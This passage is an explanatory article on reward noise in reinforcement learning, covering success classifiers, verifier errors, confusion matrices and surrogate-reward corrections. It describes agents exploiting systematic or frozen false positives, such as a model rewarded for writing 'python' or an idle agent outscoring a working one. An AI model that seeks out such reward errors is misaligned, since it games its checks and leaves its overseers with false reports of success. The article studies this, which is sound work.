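# Random and Systematic Reward Noise in Reinforcement Learning

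## How a success classifier rewards an agent that follows instructions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Sometimes the reward is unambiguous, as when the rules of a game determine who has won. In many other cases it comes from a detector, often a learned model, that estimates from a record of the agent's behaviour whether the agent completed the task.

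Detectors make mistakes, so the reward they give (the observed reward) can differ from the reward the designer intends (the true reward), which here is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training uses only the observed reward. Reward noise is the mismatch between the two rewards. Some mistakes are random, while others recur wherever the situation has a particular feature. Theorists have treated these two cases separately and reached very different conclusions about whether the agent can still learn the right behaviour.

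### States, actions, policies and returns

Suppose an agent controls a character in a small simulated room containing a red pill and a blue pill, and its instruction is "take the red pill". An attempt can end in one of three ways: the agent takes the red pill (the goal, G), it takes the blue pill (the near miss, N), or anything else happens, such as time running out (elsewhere, E). Only G is a true success, so the true reward is 1 at G and 0 at N and E. The two pills come from *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which points out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are nearly the same sentence but lead to vastly different situations.

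This room can be described in standard reinforcement learning terms. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the character stands and where the pills are. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping left or reaching out. Each action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's policy assigns a probability to every available action in every state, and training changes those probabilities. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of its states and actions. The states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.

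An agent that collects several rewards over time needs a single figure to maximise. That figure is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours quick success. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end. The policy and the environment both involve chance, so the same policy produces different returns on different attempts. The goal is therefore to maximise the average, or expected, return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

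Policy gradient methods run some episodes with the agent's current policy, then use the rewards to adjust the policy's numerical parameters. For each action in an episode, REINFORCE, one of the earliest of these methods, moves the parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely in that state, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a return of +1 raises the probability of the action the agent has just taken. If all rewards are 0 or 1, a failed episode produces no adjustment in this plain version. Its actions become less likely only when other actions become more likely, because probabilities must sum to one. Most practical versions first subtract a baseline, roughly the average return, so that behaviour that did worse than average is made less likely directly.

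This calculation multiplies the adjustment by the observed reward and doesn't take the designer's intention into account. An episode that ends at N with an observed reward of 1 therefore strengthens the actions that led to the blue pill exactly as a real success would have strengthened the actions that led to the red one.

### From an instruction to a reward

Many early successes of reinforcement learning came in settings where someone could write down the reward, such as a win or a loss, a change in game score, or the distance a simulated body has moved forward. Tasks given in ordinary language rarely allow this. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of building a house in a simulated world. The simulator holds every variable that describes the scene, but a programmer would struggle to write code that uses those variables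 to tell whether a house has been built. A robot in a real kitchen has only camera images, without any such variables. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) adds that the instruction may not specify what counts as success, as with "generate an entertaining story".

People can judge whether an agent followed an instruction, but they are slow, and a single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts. Researchers have therefore turned to success classifiers, learned models that assess whether the agent completed the task, and use these models' output as the reward. Most recent classifiers build on vision-language models, which accept both images and text and get their abilities from training on very large collections of the two together.

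One way to get a reward from such a model is to measure how similar an image, or a whole trajectory, is to the instruction. The model converts each into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and both lists have the same length. The model is trained so that the embeddings of matching pictures and sentences point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures this similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

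A raw cosine similarity is hard to interpret, so Baumli and colleagues compare the instruction with a set of alternatives. They compute the similarity of the current image to each instruction, including the actual one, and convert the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. The softmax divides each similarity by a constant, the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all the instructions. The reward is 1 if the probability of the actual instruction exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

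Whether the classifier rewards the agent depends on the alternative instructions as well as on the image. In an invented example, the episode has ended at N, and the image of the agent with the blue pill has a similarity of 0.30 to "take the blue pill", 0.28 to "take the red pill" and 0.15 to "leave the room". With a temperature of 0.01, the red-pill instruction gets a probability of about 0.12, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the episode. If the blue-pill sentence is removed from the set of alternatives, the probability of the red-pill instruction rises above 0.99 for the same image, and the agent gets its reward.

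Designs differ in when they give reward. In the system of Baumli and colleagues, the episode stops as soon as the observed reward is 1, whether or not the agent has truly finished. Huang and colleagues describe earlier systems that kept giving reward while the similarity stayed above the threshold, up to a cap, and instead propose a reward that the agent can collect only once per instruction. They also set the threshold using the similarity scores of trajectories known to match their instructions, so that a chosen share of genuine successes will pass.

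The other common approach is to ask a vision-language model whether the agent succeeded. Du and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Flamingo, on video clips that human raters had marked as successful or not. For each clip, the model receives a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and its yes or no becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Newer models can often do this without further training. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show an unmodified model the first frame of the episode, one later frame, and a picture of the finished task, and prompt it to output 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is not. Their system first checks whether any frame of the episode looks enough like the finished task. If none does, it gives a reward of 0 without querying the model.

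A yes/no verdict can have a threshold too, since a language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, found that their robot success classifier accepted too many failures when asked for a direct yes or no, so they count an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it removes some mistaken rewards but usually withholds some deserved ones.

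### Language models and their verifiers

Developers now train language models in much the same way, with the prompt in place of the instruction and the written answer in place of the trajectory. The detector is then called a verifier, meaning any program or model that scores a language model's answer during training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) group verifiers by what they compare the answer with. Some extract the final answer to a mathematics problem and test whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. Others run the answer, for example by putting a program through a set of tests or a proof through a proof checker. A third group consists of language models that act as judges.

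The usual training method is a group-based policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the verifier scores each one. The group's average score serves as the baseline, which avoids training a second model to estimate it. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. The strength of each adjustment is proportional to the answer's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

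For example, if the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Counting a detector's errors

A detector with a 0/1 output can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failure that the detector rewards, such as the blue pill accepted as the red one or an incorrect program that happens to pass its tests. A false negative is a success that the detector rejects, as when a verifier compares text character by character and marks "0.5" wrong because the reference answer is "1/2". Which verdicts count as errors depends on what the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive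 if the true reward is meant to require valid reasoning, even though it would be a success if the true reward depended only on the final answer.

To measure the two kinds of error, someone has to establish the true outcome of a sample of episodes and compare it with the detector's verdict. Suppose a person has reviewed 200 episodes of the red-pill task, with this (invented) result:

| | Detector accepts (observed reward 1) | Detector rejects (observed reward 0) | Total |
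|---|---|---|---|
| True success (ended at G) | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| True failure (ended at N or E) | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the detector rewards, here 24/120 = 0.20. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successes that it rejects, here 12/80 = 0.15. Dividing each row by its total gives the confusion matrix, the table of probabilities that each true reward level is observed as each level:

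| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| True 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, summarizes the confusion matrix in one number. In this example J = 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65. J is also the average observed reward of a success minus that of a failure, 0.85 − 0.20, and the determinant of the confusion matrix, 0.80 × 0.85 − 0.20 × 0.15. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains what different values of J mean. A perfect detector has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about the outcome, as with a coin flip or a detector that accepts everything (FPR 1, FNR 0). A negative J means that the detector rewards failures more often than successes.

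Many evaluations instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the example's balanced accuracy of 0.825 again gives a J of 0.65. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen robot detectors, and the best had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, which corresponds to a J of about 0.54.

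Unlike the false positive rate, the share of rewards that are undeserved depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the table, 24 of the 92 rewarded episodes are failures, or 26 per cent. If a less skilled agent succeeds in only 20 of its 200 episodes and the detector keeps the same two error rates, the detector accepts 17 of the 20 successes and 36 of the 180 failures. About two thirds of the rewards then go to failures, although the confusion matrix and J are unchanged.

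The matrix also combines the two kinds of failure. Suppose that 50 of the 120 failures ended at N and 70 at E. One detector could have 10 false positives at N and 14 at E, a rate of 0.20 at each. Another could have 24 false positives that are all blue pills, a rate of 0.48 at N and zero at E. Both detectors would have an FPR of 0.20 and a J of 0.65.

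## What makes a reward error random or systematic

The two red-pill detectors have the same FPR of 0.20 but would affect an agent's training differently. One is wrong equally often about both kinds of failure, so on average it rewards them equally. The other's false positives are all blue pills, so training pushes an agent that cannot yet find the red pill towards the blue one.

### True reward, bias and remainder

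For a state s and an action a, the observed reward splits into three parts:

observed reward = r(s, a) + b(s, a) + ε

Here r is the true reward. The bias b is the average observed reward for that state and action minus the true reward. The remainder ε is the difference between a single verdict and r + b, so it averages to zero for every state and action. For example, when the evenly mistaken detector scores a blue-pill episode, r is 0 and b is 0.20. In one such episode out of five the verdict is 1 and ε is 0.80, and in the other four the verdict is 0 and ε is −0.20.

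The expected return splits the same way, into a discounted sum of true rewards, a discounted sum of biases and a discounted sum of remainders. The last sum is zero for every policy, because ε averages to zero whichever states and actions the policy visits. The expected observed return, and therefore the ranking of policies, depends only on r + b. The remainder makes returns vary more between episodes, so the agent needs more episodes to tell good actions from bad ones.

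This result assumes that a verdict does not change what happens next, but in the system of Baumli and colleagues an observed reward of 1 ends the episode, so a false positive also cuts the attempt short. The result also concerns expected reward, whereas GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group before training on them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that this step is not linear, so two kinds of noise with equal expected rewards can produce different expected adjustments. A flip that hits all the answers in a group together either leaves every weight unchanged or exactly reverses it, while flips that hit answers separately change which answers rank above which.

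### Four properties behind one word

Calling a reward error "random" can mean that it averages to zero, that it depends on nothing except the true reward, that it is drawn afresh for each query, or that the agent cannot seek it out. An error can have some of these properties without the others.

Much early work on noisy rewards assumed errors that average to zero, such as those of a sensor that reads too high as often as too low. A detector with a 0/1 output cannot make errors of this kind, because it can only give a failure too much reward and a success too little. Any mistakes therefore bias the reward, even if they occur at random. With the FPR of 0.20 and FNR of 0.15 from the earlier example, b is +0.20 for every failure and −0.15 for every success. Gupta and Joshi write the average observed reward under such flips as FPR + J × true reward, which equals the true reward at both levels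 only if both error rates are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) treats flips as a biased reward and removes the bias with a recomputed, or surrogate, reward.

An error can also depend on more than the true reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) uses this property to separate random from systematic error in language-model training. It calls an error random if, given the true reward, the error is independent of both the question and the model's answer. This is also known as class-conditional noise, where the class is success or failure. The usual model flips the reward with a fixed probability, so the FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors are a function of the question and the answer, as when a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain keyword. Their FPR and FNR can change during training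 because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

Systematic errors can be hard to recognise from the data. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied agents that learn from comparisons of two pieces of behaviour. They made the errors in those comparisons depend on features of the behaviour and found that existing algorithms for filtering out noise had difficulty detecting those errors.

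A detector may or may not give the same result when it scores the same episode twice. Research on sorting shows how much this matters. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) studies comparisons that are each wrong with a fixed probability below one half, independently every time. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority result recovers the correct order with high probability, and the number of repetitions only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that errors are independent between pairs, but comparing the same pair again always gives the same result. Perfect sorting is then impossible, and no algorithm can reliably prevent some items from ending up out of place by a distance that grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

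If a reward detector with a false positive rate of 0.20 errs independently on each run, the majority of eleven verdicts on a failed episode is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time. If its errors are persistent, all eleven verdicts agree, and the majority is still wrong on 20 per cent of failed episodes. A classifier that runs the same computation on the same images makes persistent errors. A language model that samples the words of its judgement can give different verdicts on the same answer, so part of its error varies between runs. Plesner and colleagues redrew the reward flips each time a question recurred in training, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

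Finally, an error affects training only if the agent's behaviour leads to it. How often that happens depends on the agent and its environment as well as on the detector. A language model could in principle write any sentence, but training cannot reinforce one it never samples. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive "exploitable" when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

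### Testing the definitions on hard cases

The table applies these properties to six errors. Its last column shows whether each error can give a policy with a lower true return the highest observed return.

| Error | Zero on average? | Depends only on the true reward? | New draw at each query? | Within the policy's reach? | Can a worse policy come out best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean sensor noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everywhere | No |
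| Flips at constant rates | No | Yes | Yes | Everywhere | Not with a single undiscounted 0/1 verdict per episode and J > 0 |
| Rejected answer format | No | No | No | Yes | Not if the model can use another format |
| Potential-based bias | No | No | No | Yes | Not if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends |
| False positive in an unreachable state | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scattered errors that then freeze | No | Yes across states, no for the finished classifier | No | Yes | Yes |

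Sensor noise is harmless here only if the reward uses the reading directly. Suppose success means bringing a gripper within 5 cm of the pill, and the distance sensor has a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the reward is the negative of the measured distance, b is zero everywhere. If the detector instead gives 1 for any reading below 5 cm, a gripper at 6 cm gets 1 about 16 per cent of the time and one at 8 cm about 0.1 per cent of the time. Both positions are failures, so the threshold turns zero-mean noise into a systematic error that gives near misses more reward, on average, than distant ones.

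An error can also fail the independence test while b is zero. If a sensor is less precise in dim light, its error depends on the state, but b can still be zero in both bright and dim rooms. Egashira and colleagues avoid this complication by considering only 0/1 rewards, whose average determines their whole distribution.

Flips at constant rates preserve the ranking of policies when each episode gets one verdict and there is no discounting. In the running example, the expected observed return is then 0.20 + 0.65 × the probability of success, so it rises with that probability. The ranking can change if the detector gives a verdict after every step and the agent keeps all the rewards. An agent that takes the red pill at step 5, ending the episode, collects on average 4 × 0.20 + 0.85 = 1.65. One that waits out a limit of 20 steps without taking any pill collects on average 20 × 0.20 = 4. The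 error is random by the definition of Egashira and colleagues, but the agent that never finishes the task gets the higher observed return.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) notes that flips can also reverse a ranking when there are more than two levels of reward. Suppose a half-finished job is worth 0.5 and a finished job is worth 1. The detector records the half-finished job as 1 nine times out of ten and the finished job as 0 three times out of ten. If it is otherwise correct, the half-finished job earns 0.95 on average and the finished job earns 0.70.

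A verifier that rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" has a bias of −1 on correct decimal answers and no bias on correct fractions. This error is systematic and persistent, and the model can easily produce answers that trigger it. But the policy that earns the most observed reward still answers correctly, writing its answers as fractions. If the verifier instead rejects every answer to some type of question, the model cannot avoid the error because it does not choose its questions, and it learns nothing from questions of that type.

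Errors tied to format also tend to occur together, because a model often writes several answers to one question in the same form. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small language model gave to mathematics questions. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53. Eight answers with that correlation provide as much information about the error rate as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones, by a standard formula from survey sampling. The correlation was about 0.69 for answers containing square roots and close to zero for answers with units attached. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the overall correlation, since Xin did not separate them from the effect of format.

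### A bias that leaves the best policy unchanged

A systematic bias can be large and still do no harm. Engineers sometimes add rewards for progress on purpose, to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that preserves the optimal policy. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra amount

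γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum over an episode, each intermediate state's potential appears with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the episode starts in s₀ and ends after T steps in s_T, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0.2 at the door of the room, 0.5 in the middle and 0 wherever an episode ends. An agent that walks from the door to the middle and then finishes receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 for the first move and −0.5 for the second, or −0.45 after discounting. The total is −0.20. If it goes back to the door and returns to the middle before finishing, the extra rewards after discounting are 0.25, −0.288, 0.2025 and −0.3645, which also add up to −0.20. Every route from the door loses the same amount, so the bias cannot change which route is best.

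The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, or the agent may prefer a worse end state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one end state has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns γ × 1,000 and entering the second earns 100 + γ × 10, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10. Tasks that never end don't need this condition if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, because the discounted potential then shrinks to zero as the task goes on (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022).

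A false positive, the mistake that matters most for a success classifier, does not meet this condition. A false positive for the blue pill adds reward to routes that end at the blue pill and not to routes that end elsewhere. A potential that is zero at every end state would change the total reward of all these routes by the same amount, so it cannot produce this error.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states with its qualifications. Apart from multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant, only potential-based changes to the rewards for moves between states are certain to preserve the optimal policies of a discounted task when nothing further is known about its moves and rewards. Other biases may be harmless in a particular environment, but showing this requires knowing about that environment.

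Potential-based bias can still affect how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. A good potential therefore has the same effect as more accurate starting estimates, while a bad one leaves the agent with more errors to correct.

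### Errors out of reach

A detector may reward a state the agent can never reach, such as standing inside a wall. This false positive is systematic and persistent, with a bias of +1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that changing the rewards of impossible moves leaves the return of every possible trajectory unchanged, so the error has no effect on training.

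The same can happen when a state is possible but the agent never produces it. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier rewarded any answer containing the word "python". One model never wrote that word during training, so its false positive rate stayed at zero, although other models trained with the same verifier did find the word. An audit of the verifier alone could not have distinguished that model from the others.

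### Scattered errors that freeze

Errors without any pattern can still be exploitable. Suppose the agent now moves through a large building where an episode can end at any of 1,000 places without the red pill, or at one other place, G, with it. A success classifier labels G correctly but mislabels each of the 1,000 failures as a success with probability 0.01, independently of the place's position, lighting or contents. These errors arise by chance when the engineers build the classifier. Its parameters then stay fixed, so it always gives the same end state the same label.

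The probability that the classifier has no false positives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. It therefore almost certainly has at least one, and on average it has ten.

If the classifier instead made its errors independently at each visit, each failure would have a bias of 0.01, and the rest of the error would be remainder. An agent that returned to a place where it had once received a mistaken reward would get no reward 99 times out of 100. In the frozen classifier, the remainder is zero everywhere, and the bias is 1 in about ten places and zero in the others. Freezing the errors moves all of the error into the bias, which determines the expected return, without changing the average error rate.

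An untrained agent that ends its episodes at random places gets a false positive in about 1 per cent of them, so it has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one within 300 episodes. The policy gradient then makes the actions that led to the false positive more likely. If the agent ends up going to that place every time, all its failures earn a reward, and the false positive rate (FPR) measured on its own behaviour has risen from 0.01 to 1, although the classifier has not changed.

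Genuine success at G earns the same observed reward of 1, so discounting favours the closest rewarded place. If the distances to the 1,001 places are in random order, G is the closest rewarded place with a probability of about 0.10. Otherwise, the policy with the highest observed return goes to a false positive and has a true return of zero.

These errors are random across states but repeat on every visit to the same state. Before the classifier is frozen, they meet Egashira and colleagues' definition of random error, since only the true reward affects the chance of a mistake. Once it is frozen, the end state determines each verdict, so the errors are systematic and the FPR no longer stays constant during training. The ten false positives have no colour or camera angle in common, but the agent needs to return to only one of them to be wrongly rewarded again. *Reinforcement Learning with a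 Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) includes this persistence in its model, the corrupt reward MDP, where each state has a fixed rule that turns its true reward into the observed one.

How much the agent gains from a frozen error depends on how precisely it can return to it. Suppose it aims for one of the ten false positives but is equally likely to land at any of 50 neighbouring places. If the ten are scattered through the building, only about 3 per cent of its attempts earn a reward. If all ten lie within that neighbourhood, 20 per cent do, even though the overall error rate is the same. Learned classifiers often classify similar images the same way, so their errors are likely to form such clusters.

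The agent also has to meet the same situation again. Egashira and colleagues trained their models in a single pass over newly generated arithmetic problems, so a model could not return to a problem and repeat a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted. In that setting, a model can return to an error only if the error is tied to something that recurs across problems, such as a word or a format.

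## Correcting random label flips with a confusion matrix

A frozen classifier repeats its errors, so an agent can return to them. Suppose instead that the classifier errs independently at random on each verdict, with error rates that depend only on whether the agent actually succeeded. If we know the false positive and false negative rates, we can adjust the reward so that its average equals the true reward.

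### From noisy labels to a surrogate reward

The method comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples, some of which are usually mislabelled. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied two-class labels that flip at random, at a separate rate for each class. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from its label. Natarajan and colleagues used the two flip rates to build a new loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on the correct labels. A program that minimises the new loss on enough examples learns what it would have learned from clean data.

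Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to rewards. Their surrogate reward pays one amount, x₁, when the detector accepts an episode and another, x₀, when it rejects one. A true success should earn 1 on average and a true failure 0, which gives two equations:

(1 − FNR) x₁ + FNR x₀ = 1

FPR x₁ + (1 − FPR) x₀ = 0

Subtracting the second from the first leaves J(x₁ − x₀) = 1, so the two payments must differ by 1/J. Putting that difference into the second equation gives

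x₁ = (1 − FPR) / J and x₀ = −FPR / J

Suppose both error rates are 0.1, so that J = 0.8. An acceptance gives a reward of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and a rejection gives −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. On average, a true success receives 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a true failure receives 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, but no single episode receives its true reward, and a mistaken acceptance gives a larger reward than it did before the correction.

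The paper's notation is easy to misread because e₊ is the false negative rate, the probability that the higher reward appears as the lower one, and e₋ is the false positive rate. Swapping them leaves J unchanged, so the gap between the two corrected rewards stays the same, but both rewards shift by the same amount. With a false positive rate of 0.02 and a false negative rate of 0.39, the correct values are 1.66 and −0.03. Swapping the rates gives 1.03 and −0.66, and a failure then receives about −0.63 on average instead of 0.

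The method extends to any finite number of reward levels. Each row of the confusion matrix C supplies one equation: the payments, weighted by the probabilities in that row, must average to the row's true reward. If R is the list of true levels and R̂ the list of payments, the equations together read C R̂ = R, and the solution is

R̂ = C⁻¹ R

This inverse exists only if the determinant of C is not zero. For 0/1 rewards the determinant is J, so the correction fails for a detector whose verdicts carry no information. Wang and colleagues handle continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but require estimating more matrix entries.

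### What the correction guarantees and what it costs

Wang and colleagues proved their main result for Q-learning, a method that keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action. That number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the program moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

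Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r̂ + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r̂ is the surrogate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. In a finite MDP with a known, invertible confusion matrix, these estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal values for the true reward. The step sizes α must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The proof requires only that the surrogate reward have the correct mean and bounded variance, because each estimate averages over many visits.

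Convergence takes longer than with true rewards. Wang and colleagues derived an upper bound on the number of samples needed to come within a chosen distance of the optimal return, for a version of Q-learning that can request samples of any state and action. Reward noise multiplies this bound by 1/det(C)², which is 1/J² for 0/1 rewards. The factor is 1.56 at J = 0.8, about 2.4 at J = 0.65 (the detector in the running example), and 25 at J = 0.2.

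Training needs the extra samples because the surrogate varies more than the true reward. With M reward levels and a largest reward of Rmax, the surrogate's variance is at most M²Rmax²/det(C)², or 4/J² for 0/1 rewards. This bound is loose. If FPR and FNR are both 0.4, then J = 0.2, and the surrogate reward is 3 for an observed 1 and −2 for an observed 0. Its variance for a given true outcome is 0.4 × 0.6/0.2² = 6, while the bound is 100. A variance of 6 is still large for a reward that should be 0 or 1, and the variance grows without limit as J approaches zero. Wang and colleagues therefore also allow a weighted mix of the observed and surrogate rewards, which lowers the variance but reintroduces some of the bias.

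### Estimating the matrix by majority vote

The error rates are rarely known in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate them during training from repeated visits to the same state and action. Their program stores every reward observed for each combination of state and action and, once it has enough, takes the most frequent level as the true reward. It then pools all combinations with the same presumed true reward and calculates the share of their observations at each level. These shares form the estimated matrix. For example, if the detector accepted a combination eight times out of ten, the program takes 1 as the true reward and counts the two rejections as false negatives.

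The vote requires the true reward of each combination to be the same every time, because otherwise repeated observations cannot separate chance in the task from errors in the detector. It also requires several fresh verdicts per combination, so it fails when the detector repeats the same error each time. With few visits, the estimated flip rate is too low. In the extreme case, a single observation always agrees with its own majority, so its errors are never counted. With three observations per combination and a flip rate of 0.30, the minority verdicts make up only 21 per cent on average.

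Most environments have too many states for such repeats, so Wang and colleagues grouped the states. They divided the states of CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, into 80 cells, and those of a pendulum task into 16,000. For Atari video games, they treated 32 consecutive images as one state and kept only the latest 1,000 states. Discarding old observations also let the estimate follow changes in the detector. In a small test problem whose error rates changed three times during training, the estimated matrix adjusted each time.

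### Results on CartPole and Atari

The experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and use the games and algorithms of that time. CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed, so the best possible score is 200. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. The table shows average scores for plain Q-learning and for DQN, a version that uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values.

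| Algorithm and flip rate | Observed reward | Surrogate, known rates | Surrogate, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 0.1 | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| Q-learning, 0.3 | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| Q-learning, 0.7 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| DQN, 0.3 | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 |
| DQN, 0.7 | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |

The correction made little difference at low flip rates and a very large one at 0.7. When seven in ten rewards of +1 turn into −1, the average observed reward per step is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent loses less by letting the pole fall at once than by balancing it. Smoothing the observed rewards without correcting them did not help, because an average of biased rewards is still biased. DQN scored 15.6 that way at a flip rate of 0.7. Smoothing the surrogate rewards raised its score slightly, from 189.3 to 195.9.

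The good scores with estimated flip rates are puzzling when the actual flip rate is 0.7, because a majority vote should pick the wrong reward level if most readings are wrong. The published algorithm has no step that deals with this case.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on five Atari games with PPO, a policy gradient method. With estimated rates, the correction raised the average score by 84.6 per cent at a noise level of 0.1 and by 80.8 per cent at 0.3. High-scoring games dominate these averages, and results varied by game. At 0.3, the score in Carnival rose from 920 to 4,094, while the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. With known rates, the Seaquest score rose to 728, so errors in the estimated matrix may have caused the fall. Each score is an average of only three training runs.

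### When the correction changes the best policy

Random flips do not change the ranking of policies when rewards are 0 or 1, each episode gets one verdict, there is no discounting and J is positive. The surrogate subtracts FPR and divides by J, which also preserves the ranking. Any benefit must therefore come from how the training algorithm responds to the size of the rewards.

The correction can change the best policy when the number of verdicts varies, as it does in CartPole. Suppose a detector with an FPR of 0.01 and an FNR of 0.09 checks the red-pill agent after every step, and the first acceptance ends the episode. An agent that stands still for 200 steps receives a mistaken reward with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87. Another agent walks for nine steps and takes a pill on the tenth. The pill is red 70 per cent of the time, and either pill ends the episode. This agent collects 0.67 on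 average, so standing still earns more observed reward.

With J = 0.90, the surrogate reward is 1.10 for an acceptance and −0.011 for a rejection. An idle episode has on average 0.87 acceptances and 85.7 rejections, so its average total reward is zero. The working agent averages 0.64, which is its probability of reaching the red pill before a false positive ends the attempt. The correction fixes the reward, but false positives still end some attempts early. It also works only if the system gives the small negative reward after every rejection. If rejections earned zero instead, the system would still favour the idle agent.

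The correction also matters when there are more than two reward levels. Suppose a finished job is worth 2, a half-finished job 1 and anything else 0. The detector is always right about the two lower levels but reads a finished job as 0 with probability 0.6. Finishing the job then earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, less than stopping halfway. The first two rows of the matrix give payments of 0 for an observed 0 and 1 for an observed 1. The third row requires

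0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × x₂ = 2

so an observed 2 pays 5. A policy that always finishes the job now earns 5 in 40 per cent of its episodes and nothing in the others, which averages to the correct 2. Here the correction does change which policy comes out best, but only with the right matrix. A majority vote would assign finished jobs a true reward of 0, their most common reading.

### Replacing the vote with a learned critic

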